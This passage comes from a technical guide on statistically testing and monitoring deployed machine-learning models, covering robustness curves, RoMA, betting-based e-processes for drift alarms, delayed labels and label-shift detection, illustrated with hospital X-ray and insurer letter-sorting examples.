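| Heart disease diagnosis | Above 1 | 0.28 |

The index ranks the cancer-deaths model as the most robust, although its error doubles at a lower noise level than any other model's. At σ = 1, its fitted curve is over 90 times the clean error, compared with 1.9 times for the heart-disease model. The index removes L and U and compares only the shapes of the curves, so it ranks a late rise to a huge error as more robust than an early rise to a modest one. Deployers would do better to use the curve instead of the index.

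Even the doubling point can mislead, because a very accurate model has a small error to double. The digit model's clean error was 0.014 and the heart disease model's was 0.106, so the digit model remains far more accurate after its error has doubled. The comparison is also unfair for the two models of death and vaccination rates, because Levene and Harris tested them on the same 31 data points they had trained them on. To decide whether to use a model, the deployer should compare the error itself with a tolerance in the original units, such as euros per claim.

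### When alterations occur together

An input can have two faults at once, such as a letter that is both faint and crooked, and together they can do more damage than their separate effects suggest. In Berghoff and colleagues' traffic-sign tests, the robustness score was 94.7% when the sign shifted within the picture and 93.0% when its size changed. With both changes together, the score was 85.5%, lower than the 88% or so expected if the two kinds of failure had been independent.

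The number of requests grows quickly when testers try every combination of alterations. With three alterations, each absent or at one of five severity levels, there are 6³ = 216 combinations. One is the clean input, 15 have a single alteration, 75 have two and 125 have all three. Testing them all on 2,000 letters takes 432,000 requests.

TestifAI, which Arif and colleagues built, tests a model on clean inputs, single alterations and pairs of alterations, then predicts its accuracy under combinations of three or four. It makes these predictions with a random forest, a standard method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest learns from the pairs how alterations affect each other, because they often interact. If they acted independently, TestifAI could multiply the separate accuracies. A model that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy under three separate alterations would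 then keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three.

Arif and colleagues compared the predictions with full results on five tasks, four using images and one that involved judging whether two questions had the same meaning. Skipping the 125 triples avoided 58% of the model runs. TestifAI can also stop a test early once the results from successive batches of inputs agree, which raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on four of the tasks. This stopping rule worked well in their experiments but has no statistical guarantee.

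The paper's main result is an error of less than 7% in the predicted accuracy over groups of combinations. The error reached 11 percentage points on one task for combinations in which all three alterations were at severity 3 or above, where it matters most. These combinations are the furthest from anything in the forest's training data. The insurer could use TestifAI to find where accuracy begins to fall, but it should then directly test the severe combinations that occur in its post. Arif and colleagues found that adding a modest number of real three-way tests improved the predictions.

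### Testing a single input

A stress test gives an average over many inputs, but the deployer sometimes needs to know about a single input. The hospital may want to know whether ordinary sensor noise would change the model's reading of a particular X-ray, for instance because it plans to use that image as a reference case.

An organisation can add random noise to many copies of an X-ray and count the wrong outputs. Each noisy copy is an independent trial with the same unknown failure probability, so the count follows a binomial distribution. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) recommends an exact binomial test with the null hypothesis that the failure probability is above a limit.

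Suppose the limit is 1% and the model fails on 3 of 1,000 noisy copies. At a failure probability of exactly 1%, the hospital would expect ten failures. The p-value is the probability of three or fewer:

Σ (from i = 0 to 3) C(1000, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(1000 − i) ≈ 0.010

Here C(1000, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 1,000 copies fail. The hospital can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level and conclude that the failure probability is below 1%. The 95% upper bound is about 0.8%. This result applies only to this X-ray and to noise from the distribution the hospital used.

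A test needs enough draws to show that failures are rare. Mu and Lim criticise Robey and colleagues for judging each input from the share of failures in 100 draws. If the limit on the failure probability is 1%, even 100 draws with no failures give a p-value of 0.37, which is too high to show that the probability is below the limit. Mu and Lim also warn against replacing the exact test with the Agresti–Coull interval, which is an approximation. Their worked example doesn't support the warning, because they treat an interval wholly above the limit as evidence that the failure probability is below it. Still, a computer can calculate the exact test instantly, so a deployer has no reason to approximate.

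Researchers often describe a whole model by the share of inputs that pass such a test, but this share doesn't show how badly the other inputs fail. Mu and Lim prefer what they call tower robustness, the probability that the model is correct when both the input and its alteration are random. They derive upper and lower bounds on it from the share of inputs that pass, but these can be very far apart. If 90% of inputs pass at a 1% limit with a 5% false alarm rate, their formulas put tower robustness between 80% and 99.9%. The insurer can get a much narrower range from an ordinary stress test with one random alteration per letter, because accuracy on the altered letters directly estimates tower robustness.

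### RoMA and failures too rare to count

The binomial test needs many draws when the limit is very low. To show that the model errs on fewer than one in 10,000 noisy copies of an X-ray, the hospital would need about 30,000 draws without a single error. Counting errors also discards information, because a copy that the model barely classified correctly counts the same as one it classified correctly with high confidence.

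*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) uses the confidence scores to recover some of this information. The method, Robustness Measurement and Assessment, has five steps.

1. Draw random alterations of one input, usually 1,000, all within a stated size.
2. For each altered copy, record the highest confidence that the model gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), using the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails.
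4. If they do not, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln x if λ is zero. Software chooses the λ that makes the scores look most normal. Check again, and report a failure of the method if they are still not normal.
5. Calculate how many standard deviations the threshold for a confident error, such as 60%, lies above the mean score. The normal distribution then gives the probability that a new alteration exceeds it.

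In one example, the wrong-label scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The 60% threshold was therefore about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of about 4%. In another example, after a Box–Cox transformation, the threshold was 3.71 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of about one in 10,000.

RoMA does not count errors the network makes with confidence below the threshold. Levy and Katz justify this by assuming that a safety-critical system would warn its operator when confidence was low. The insurer's letter sorter may have no such warning, in which case RoMA would miss some of its errors.

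One evaluation of RoMA used an image classifier and 10,000 small photographs in ten categories. The scores were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of the photographs before the transformation. After the transformation, RoMA produced a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. The average failure probability ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats, a nearly fivefold difference that an overall average would hide. These averages exclude the photographs for which RoMA produced no result, and the model may not be equally robust on those.

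The main weakness is the tail of the fitted curve, because 1,000 scores contain almost no information about events that occur once in 10,000 draws. Levy and Katz say that the normality check guarantees a sound result, but passing it means only that the test found no clear departure from the bell curve. Treating a pass as proof that the scores are normally distributed is the same mistake as treating a non-significant drop in accuracy as proof of no drop.

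Suppose that one noise pattern in 2,000 hides a decisive spot on the X-ray and causes a confident error, while all the other scores follow a bell curve that implies one failure in a million. A sample of 1,000 draws has a 61% chance of containing none of the bad patterns. RoMA would then estimate the failure probability at one in a million, which is 500 times too low. The binomial test on the same draws would show only that the probability is below 0.3%, a looser but correct bound. A later section covers simulation methods designed for very small probabilities, which search for such failures instead of extrapolating to them.

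### RoMA on language models

RoMA needs a confidence score for every label, so it cannot work on a service that returns only text. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) applied it to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, that had been trained to label sentences as positive or negative. Despite the paper's title, these are small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

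The researchers first replaced words with others of similar meaning. The scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other, and average robustness was about 97% for both. They then replaced single characters to imitate typos. This time the scores were not normally distributed even after the Box–Cox transformation, so the method's guarantee no longer applied. Even so, the estimates from a sample of 500 sentences, 94.4% and 93.9%, were within 0.2 percentage points of the figures they got by trying every possible replacement in all 1,821 sentences.

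Levy and colleagues also compared RoMA with an exact method on six networks small enough for the exact method to handle, and the two agreed to within one percentage point. The failure probabilities ranged from 10.6% to 95%. Simple counting also works well in that range, where 1,000 draws would give a standard error between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points. The only reason to prefer RoMA to counting is to measure rare failures, and neither comparison shows that it is accurate for those.

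### A proposal for regulatory certificates

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using RoMA for official safety certificates. They want to supply the numerical limits that the AI Act lacks. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of alterations that the system must withstand. The developer then runs RoMA on many inputs from each category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is below the limit. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so an outside body could repeat it after every update.

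The scheme leaves the hardest decisions to the regulator. Levy and Perl compare the failure limit to a speed limit, which no engineer can calculate because it reflects how many accidents a society will accept. They call for public deliberation on these limits but do not say how it should work. The regulator must also agree with the developer on the range of alterations. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a poor choice would produce a valid certificate for the wrong conditions.

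Their example is a car's automatic braking system, for which they borrow aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They describe the procedure but report no measurements, and the numbers suggest why such a certificate would be out of reach. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from the true mean. For a margin t at 99% confidence, it requires

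n = ln(100)/(2t²)

A failure limit of one in a billion would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the estimated failure probability were zero for every one of them. A limit of 1% would require at least 23,000 images, each with its own set of altered copies, which is feasible. The one-in-a-billion limit is per hour, whereas RoMA gives a probability per altered image, and a car's camera takes many images an hour. Hoeffding's margin accounts for error from sampling the images, but not for error in the fitted tails.

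When the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of alterations until the scores are, for example by testing synonyms instead of typos. The insurer's certificate would then cover a problem its model may not have, and would not cover the typos its customers make. It would be better to keep the typos and count failures, accepting a less ambitious limit. Levy and Perl concede that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and they exclude deliberate attacks from the certificate.

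### Separating the effect of an alteration from random variation

Suppose the insurer also uses a language model to summarise letters. It adds a few typos to a letter and gets a different summary. The typos may not be the cause, since the model's summaries vary even when the letter is unchanged. The model produces summaries rather than labels, so the insurer can't count how many labels are right or wrong, and the service may not return confidence scores.

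*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, which Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, describes a test that needs only text. The insurer collects, say, 20 summaries of the clean letter and 20 of the altered one. It scores the similarity of each pair of clean summaries, which gives 190 scores, and of each clean summary with each altered one, which gives 400. If the typos made no difference, the two sets of scores should look alike. A single number measures how much the sets differ.

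To test whether that number is larger than chance would produce, the insurer shuffles all 40 summaries, splits them into two random groups of 20 and recalculates the number. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the number is at least as large as the original. The original number indicates the size of the effect, which the insurer can compare with a tolerance.

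Rauba and colleagues used the test to check whether eight language models respond to changes that should matter and ignore changes that should not. When they set the threshold so that 5% of the irrelevant changes gave a significant result, only between 2% and 23% of the relevant changes did. A low rate can mean either that a model ignored the change or that the test failed to detect the model's response, so these rates do not measure the power of the test alone.

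A significant result for the insurer would mean that the typos changed the distribution of summaries, but not necessarily for the worse. For example, the summaries may have become slightly shorter without leaving anything out. A similarity measure that compares wording is also more sensitive to harmless rephrasing than one that compares meaning. The insurer would still have to read some summaries from both groups to find out whether the typos had made the summaries worse.

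## How can accuracy be checked continuously without raising false alarms?

The tests described so far suit a single planned comparison, such as the one the insurer makes after a suspected update. But accuracy can fall on any day, because providers change models without notice and inputs change too. To catch a fall early, the hospital has a radiologist check a random sample of the model's X-ray readings each day and reviews the results that evening. An ordinary test repeated every evening will eventually raise a false alarm.

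### Why repeating a test breaks its guarantee

Suppose the hospital tests each day's sample separately at a false alarm rate of 5%. If accuracy never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after 10 days, 64% after 20 and 95% after 60.

The hospital could instead test all the readings collected so far. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the probability of at least one false alarm grows more slowly, but it still grows. For a two-sided 5% test on equal daily samples, it is about 14% after 5 tests, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% if the hospital never stops testing.

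Another common practice is to rerun a test on a window of recent results whenever a new result arrives. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tried this on streams of scores in which nothing changed, and the test raised a false alarm on 75% of them.

One solution is to divide the 5% false alarm rate among the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, examined a schedule that gives look number i a share of 6/(π²i²), so the shares never add up to more than one. With a total of 5%, the first look gets 3% and the hundredth gets 0.0003%. This restores the guarantee, but the test loses much of its power because the correction doesn't account for the overlap between looks.

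### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose false alarm guarantee holds however often the deployer checks it. It is easiest to understand as the winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model errs on at most 5% of X-rays, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 10%. It starts with an imaginary €1 and bets all its money on each checked reading in turn. After each reading, it multiplies its money by the probability of that outcome at a 10% error rate, divided by the probability at 5%:

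- For an error, the multiplier is 0.10/0.05 = 2.
- For a correct reading, it is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947.

If the error rate is exactly 5%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. If the error rate is lower, the hospital loses money on average. After 80 readings with 4 errors, the number expected at a 5% error rate, it has about 26 cents. With 10 errors, it has 2¹⁰ × 0.947⁷⁰, or about €23.

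The alarm threshold comes from Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. It states that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is €20, so 10 errors in 80 readings are enough for an alarm.

To see why the inequality holds, suppose the hospital stops betting as soon as it has €20. Stopping cannot turn a fair or losing game into a winning one, so the hospital still ends with at most €1 on average. If it reached €20 more than one time in twenty, that average would be above €1. This is true however often the hospital checks its money, so it can check after every reading. In a simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), an e-process of this kind had a false alarm rate of 4.2% over 500 observations, even with aggressive early stopping.

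If the error rate is 10% from the start, the hospital needs about 160 readings on average to reach €20. But the bet works badly against smaller rises. At a true error rate of 7%, the null hypothesis is false, yet the hospital's money tends to shrink because the gains from errors don't make up for the losses on correct readings. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* warns that a badly chosen alternative can leave the method powerless in this way.

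The hospital can protect itself against betting on the wrong error rate by splitting its €1 between several bets, such as one on 7% and one on 10%. The combined bet is still fair under the null hypothesis. If the true error rate is 7%, splitting the money instead of putting it all on 7% raises the average wait for an alarm from roughly 800 readings to 1,000. The hospital can also adjust its bets as it learns, provided it fixes each bet before seeing the outcome.

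### When the original error rate is uncertain

In practice, the hospital has only an estimate of the model's original error rate, say 5% from 50 errors in 1,000 X-rays checked before the model went into use. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this uncertainty as follows.

1. The hospital sets a tolerance, say 2 percentage points, and a total false alarm rate of 5%.
2. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the original error rate, using half of the 5%. For 50 errors in 1,000, an exact binomial calculation gives about 6.5%.
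3. After each new checked reading, it calculates a lower confidence bound on the current error rate, using the other half. This bound must be valid at all times at once, which an ordinary confidence interval is not. One way to get it is to bet against every possible error rate and take the lowest that the bets have not yet rejected.
4. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance, here 8.5%.

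Suppose both bounds are correct and the error rate has risen by no more than the tolerance of 2 points. The current error rate is then at most the original rate plus 2 points, which is at most 8.5%. The lower bound is below the current rate, so it is also below 8.5% and there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the bounds to be wrong, and the probability of that is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.

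The choice of bound affects whether the hospital detects a real rise in errors. With Hoeffding's inequality, which the last section used for safety certificates, the upper bound on the original error rate would be 9.3% and the alarm line would be 11.3%. The model's error rate could then double to 10% and the hospital would probably never get an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that become narrower when the errors vary little.

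Even with the better bound, an error rate just above the threshold takes a long time to detect. If the model errs on 15% of X-rays from the first day of monitoring, the hospital needs roughly 170 checked readings to detect the problem with the best possible bet. If the model errs on 10%, the hospital needs about 2,700.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on image classifiers. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and gave it altered ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only shifting the digit within the picture consistently raised the alarm, although this is arguably the mildest of the alterations to a human eye. In another experiment, the network returned a set of possible labels, tuned to leave out the correct one at most 10% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently raised the alarm.

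The method's main advantage over tests for any change in the data is that it ignores harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas also ran one of those tests, a conformal test martingale, which accumulates evidence of change when new cases look unusual compared with earlier ones. It responded in much the same way to slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift. It also missed a harmful shift that was present from the first day, because there were no cases from before the shift to compare with.

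### When the guarantee does not apply

These guarantees assume that the bet accounts for any dependence between the monitored results. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a conformal test martingale to monitor forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. All 135 of their runs on unaltered data raised an alarm, when at most about 7 should have if the assumption had held.

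Some of these alarms may have been correct, since real traffic and weather do change. But the system raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data with no change. When Han and Qu gave the same test independent scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. The scores in their system were not independent, because successive forecasts covered mostly the same hours and each alarm altered the forecasting model whose errors the monitor was measuring.

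The hospital's case is simpler, but a faulty scanner could still produce ten errors in one morning. Before relying on a monitor, the hospital should run it on data from past periods when accuracy was stable and count the false alarms.

### False alarms against delay

A single bet loses almost all its money during a long good period. At an error rate of 5%, the hospital's €1 typically shrinks to less than a millionth of a euro over 1,000 readings. If the error rate then rises to 10%, the hospital needs another 970 readings on average to reach €20, instead of the 160 it would need starting from €1. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas is also slow to detect a change partway through, because its lower bound is then for the average error rate since monitoring began. If the rate jumps to 15% after 1,000 readings at 5%, that average takes another 540 readings to pass 8.5%.

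The hospital can avoid much of this delay by making a separate bet for every possible starting date. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) divides €1 among these bets, giving the bet that starts at observation τ a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)). Together, the bets are still a fair game that starts with €1, so Ville's inequality still applies.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give up the lifetime guarantee to get a faster alarm. In one version of their approach, the hospital adds a fresh €1 before each reading, so its money D follows the rule

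D(new) = (D(old) + 1) × multiplier

If accuracy hasn't changed, the money grows by at most €1 per reading on average. With an alarm threshold of €A, the average wait for a false alarm (the average run length) is therefore at least A readings. A threshold of €20 would guarantee an average wait of only 20 readings, so the hospital needs a much higher one, such as €10,000.

The table shows how many readings each method needs on average to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%.

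| Method | False alarm guarantee | Rise after 1,000 readings | Rise after 10,000 readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single bet | At most 5%, ever | 970 | 8,250 |
| €1 divided among all starting dates | At most 5%, ever | Up to 830 | Up to 1,050 |
| Fresh €1 for each reading, threshold 10,000 | At least 10,000 readings on average | Up to 460 | Up to 460 |

If the radiologist checks 40 readings a day, the last method detects the rise within about 12 days on average. A false alarm will eventually occur, but on average not for at least 250 days. This trade-off seems worthwhile if a false alarm means only an afternoon of extra checking, but the hospital may prefer the lifetime guarantee if an alarm means taking the model out of service.

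A method without such a guarantee can still do better in a particular setting. Farran compared his e-process, which monitors whether predicted probabilities match outcomes, with seven detectors from a standard software library. Each of 10,000 simulated streams changed after 2,500 observations. The e-process raised a false alarm on 3.8% of streams and took an average of 77 observations to detect a sudden change. The ADWIN detector raised a false alarm on only 0.9% of streams and took an average of 27 observations. But ADWIN's guarantee covers only a single window of data, so its false alarm rate could be higher on a longer stream. Four of the other detectors, all at their default settings, raised false alarms on about 90% of streams or more.

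### Finding when the change began

An alarm shows that accuracy has probably fallen but not when the fall began. The hospital needs that date to decide which patients' X-rays to read again. With the single bet, the best estimate of the date is when the hospital's money was at its lowest, because the readings since then favour a 10% error rate over 5% more strongly than the readings since any other point.

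Farran's method similarly looks back to estimate when the change began, choosing the point after which the evidence of a change is strongest. For sudden changes, this estimate was wrong by only 1.2 observations on average, although the alarm came 77 observations late. When the change began in one part of the input range and spread in stages, the average error was about 1,840 observations, because the method tended to pick the last and largest stage.

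A single estimate of the date a change began doesn't show how uncertain that estimate is. In *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, Saha and Ramdas (2025) construct a confidence set, a list of dates on which the change could have begun. They test each possible date against the data and keep those that the test doesn't reject. Their method works with any alarm rule that the deployer can run on simulated data.

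Saha and Ramdas also prove a limit on methods with a guaranteed average run length. Such methods eventually raise a false alarm, and if no change has happened yet, no list of past dates can contain the right one. Their set of dates therefore has 95% coverage only when the alarm comes after a real change. Before using these dates, the hospital should confirm on a fresh sample of readings that accuracy has fallen.

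### Correct answers that arrive late

The hospital's radiologist supplies correct answers the same day, but other deployers have to wait. A bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it weeks later. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated waits of 30 to 180 days in fraud detection. The bank can watch its inputs in the meantime, but in these simulations that failed to reveal changes in fraud that left the inputs looking the same. (The next section covers monitoring without correct answers.)

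When the correct answers arrive late, alarms are delayed, but false alarms do not necessarily result. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) includes a proof that a betting test keeps its guarantee if the length of the wait is independent of whether the model was right. The deployer processes the answers in the order they arrive and fixes its bet before each batch.

That condition can easily fail. Suppose the hospital had no radiologist to spare and relied on patients' later diagnoses. A patient with a missed fracture might return within a week, while confirming that a patient was healthy could take months. The first diagnoses to arrive would then mostly reveal the network's errors, and the hospital would get a false alarm. It could avoid this by waiting the same period after every reading, say six months, before counting it.

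A fixed wait doesn't help if some answers never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes estimates that are only late from those that are biased because the model's decision or the correct answer affects whether that answer arrives. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The insurer has the same problem if it learns of wrongly sorted letters only when a clerk complains, but it can fix this by having someone read a random sample of letters.

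### What monitoring costs

Each correct answer takes up a radiologist's time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer of these answers because a second model supplies provisional ones for unchecked X-rays. Suppose the provisional answers imply that the hospital's model errs on 12% of unchecked X-rays. On the X-rays the radiologist has checked, they imply an error rate of 11%, but the true rate is 8%. The provisional answers overstate the error rate there by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 3%, or 9%. This estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, but a poor model saves the radiologist little time.

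The gains in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were modest. On an image task with gradually increasing noise, they used one correct answer and 15 unchecked images at each step. The average error passed the tolerance at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which used only the correct answers. A monitor with no correct answers raised no alarm during the experiment. Zhang and colleagues allowed a total false alarm rate of 25%, so a deployer that insisted on 5% would wait longer for an alarm.

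Some deployers use a strong language model instead of a person to judge outputs such as summaries. Li scores every output with a cheap model and sends a random sample to a judge that costs eight times as much per call. Sending 30% of outputs to the judge cost 43% as much as sending them all, but in 28% of runs the monitor missed a simulated drop in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop in a test where it was mild, so Li runs a separate bet for each topic and raises the threshold to account for the number of bets.

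The judge's provider may change the judge too, so a fall in scores could come from a stricter judge rather than worse summaries. Li therefore has the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already scored. Changes in the summaries can't affect these scores, so if the scores change, the judge has changed. When Li replaced the judge with another version of Google's Gemini, the method correctly identified a change of judge in all 60 runs.

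### Monitoring loan risk without using accuracy

Accuracy is a poor metric to monitor when the predicted event is rare. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studies models that estimate each borrower's probability of paying off a mortgage early in a given month. In the study's data up to 2015, about 1.5% of loans were paid off early in an average month, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right about 98.5% of the time.

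The number of early repayments also rises and falls with interest rates, because borrowers refinance when rates drop. The model's probabilities may then all be too low, although it still identifies correctly which borrowers are most likely to repay. Xu separates these two problems with the formula

P(early repayment) = σ(α + βθ)

Here θ is the model's prediction in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The intercept α (not the false alarm rate here) moves all the predictions up or down. The calibration slope β describes how strongly the predictions separate borrowers who repay early from those who don't. Xu monitors this slope instead of accuracy.

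Xu removes the effect of interest rates by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and looking only at which loans were repaid. Suppose that exactly one of two loans is repaid early, and that the model gave the first loan four times the odds of the second. If the slope is 1, the probability that it was the first loan is 4/5. If the slope is 0.5, the odds ratio falls from 4 to √4 = 2 and the probability falls to 2/3. The intercept affects both loans equally and cancels out. Xu can therefore use each month's repayments to bet against the hypothesis that the slope is still above a limit, with the alarm set at 20.

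Xu applied this to data on 1.3 million loans from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company. The slope was 0.759 in the initial period, and Xu set the limit at 0.646 to allow for sampling error and a tolerance of 0.10. Xu then followed two models from January 2016 to August 2025, one retrained every year and the other left unchanged since 2015. A separate monitor of the intercept raised an alarm for both models in January 2018, but the slope bet never reached 20 for either. On this evidence, a lender would correct the overall level of the predictions before considering a new model.

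Xu's third monitor tests for any change in the slope, even one within the tolerance. It calculates confidence ranges from every possible starting month and raises an alarm when no single slope fits them all. It signalled a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018, although that model's slope over the whole period was 0.76, well above the limit. The method guarantees only that false alarms take at least 20 months to occur on average, which is weak for a study of 116 months. Simulations on the same loans with a constant slope are stronger evidence against a false alarm, since at most about 4% produced one.

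Ignoring the intercept can slow detection. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, Xu lowered the slope from 1 to 0.55 over a year. A restarted version of the slope bet detected the fall in 99% of runs, with a median delay of 45 months. A conventional detector took 16 months, but it raised an alarm in 81% of runs with a large change in the intercept alone.

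## What can be tested when the correct answers are unknown?

Most of the monitors in the last section need at least some correct answers, which may be scarce, expensive or months late. But the deployer has the inputs and the model's outputs straight away, at no extra cost. Several methods use this data to judge whether accuracy has fallen, but all depend on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

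### A loss that these tests cannot detect

Suppose the insurer's model sorts 90% of letters correctly. A regulator then rules that letters asking why a payment is late are complaints, although the insurer has always treated them as claims. These make up 8% of the letters, and the model sorts them all as claims. The ruling lowers the model's accuracy to 82%, but the letters and the model's outputs look the same as before.

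No test that uses only inputs and outputs can detect this loss. The proof takes two lines:

1. Inputs and outputs have the same distribution whether or not the correct answers have changed.
2. Therefore P(alarm if the answers changed) = P(alarm if nothing changed) ≤ α.

The power of such a test can't exceed its false alarm rate. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the insurer would get an alarm at most 5% of the time, and only by chance, even if it tested a million letters. A change in the rule that links inputs to correct answers is called concept drift.

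### Covariate shift and label shift

Deployers can test more if they assume that the data has changed in a particular way. Under covariate shift, the distribution p(x) of inputs x changes, but the probability p(y | x) of each correct answer y given the input does not. Under label shift, the frequency p(y) of each correct answer changes, but the distribution p(x | y) of inputs with that answer does not.

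The growing share of handwritten letters described in the first section is a covariate shift. The insurer already knows the model's accuracy on each kind of letter, so it can calculate the new overall accuracy from the new mix without any new correct answers. This doesn't work for a kind of letter on which the insurer has never tested the model, such as a photo taken with a phone. The method is also harder to apply to X-rays, which don't divide neatly into two kinds, so the hospital needs another way to estimate which ones the model will get wrong.

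Label shift is plausible when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes shadows on an X-ray. During a flu outbreak, more of the hospital's patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia still looks the same on the X-rays.

### A real shift that raises accuracy

Suppose the hospital's model flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia and 20% of those who don't. If a share π of patients have pneumonia, the share that the model flags is

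0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.7π

Normally the model flags 27% of patients, which corresponds to a pneumonia frequency of π = 10%. One winter it flags 41%. If only the frequency of pneumonia has changed, π is now (0.41 − 0.2)/0.7 = 30%. The model's accuracy is 0.9π + 0.8(1 − π), so it has risen from 81% to 83%, even though the shift is large and real.

The calculation depends on the label-shift assumption. Suppose pneumonia is as common as before, but on images from a new scanner the model flags 36% of healthy patients instead of 20%. The model again flags 41% of patients overall, but its accuracy is now 67%.

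| | Before | More pneumonia | New scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with pneumonia | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Patients flagged | 27% | 41% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 83% | 67% |
| Pneumonia cases missed, per 1,000 patients | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged, per 1,000 patients | 180 | 140 | 320 |

The flag rate alone can't distinguish between these two explanations, but a radiologist who read a few dozen of the flagged X-rays probably could. The table also shows that accuracy can rise even when the model misses more cases of pneumonia, as in the outbreak, where it misses three times as many.

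The estimate is also subject to sampling error. With 500 X-rays, the standard error of a 41% flag rate is 2.2 points. Dividing by 0.7, the difference between the flag rates for patients with pneumonia (90%) and without it (20%), gives a standard error of 3.1 points for the share of patients with pneumonia, so the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 36%. If the model flagged both groups equally often, its flag rate could not be used to estimate how common the disease was.

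### Comparing outputs then and now

The hospital can use a chi-squared test to check whether the model's flag rate has changed. The test compares the counts in each category with those expected if the rate had stayed the same. If the model flagged 135 of 500 X-rays last month and 205 of 500 this month, the p-value is about three in a million.

This is the simplest form of black-box shift detection, a method that Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2018. Under label shift, a change in how often each class occurs also changes how often the model predicts each class, provided that its typical errors on the different classes are distinct enough. The deployer can therefore compare a few output frequencies instead of thousands of pixels. If the model returns confidence scores, the deployer can compare those instead. For each class, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between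 the old and new cumulative distributions of the scores. With ten classes, the deployer runs ten tests and raises an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 0.5%, which keeps the total false alarm rate at or below 5%.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an early comparison of these methods, is still a useful guide to how much data they need. It tested them on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. Rabanser and colleagues added noise, rotated or shifted the images, removed images of one class or made adversarial changes, and applied most of these changes to 10%, 50% or all of the images. The table shows how often four of the methods detected a change, averaged over all the changes.

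| What the test compares | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence scores | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted labels | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Old and new images, using a trained classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The method in the last row trains a second model to tell old images from new ones. If that model does better than chance on images it wasn't trained on, the new images differ systematically from the old ones.

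Confidence scores worked best overall, even for changes that were not label shifts. On average, a deployer that received only labels detected fewer changes with 1,000 images than a deployer with scores did with 100. Detection rates varied widely between alterations. With scores from 1,000 images, the test detected 97% of the strongest rotations, shifts and zooms but only 10% of the weakest noise. It detected the removal of images from one class 40% of the time, although the theory behind the method covers this case. One reason is that removing a tenth of the images in one of ten classes changes the class frequencies by only about one percentage point.

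These tests detect change, which may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one side, then ran it on photographs taken from the other. The test correctly detected a shift, but the model was as accurate as before. They also found a shift between the official training and test sets of a handwritten-digit dataset, where the sixes slant differently, and it was also harmless. To find out whether a change matters, they suggest having a person label the new images that look least like the old ones and checking the model on those. This takes few labels, but accuracy on those images can be much lower than accuracy on all the new images.

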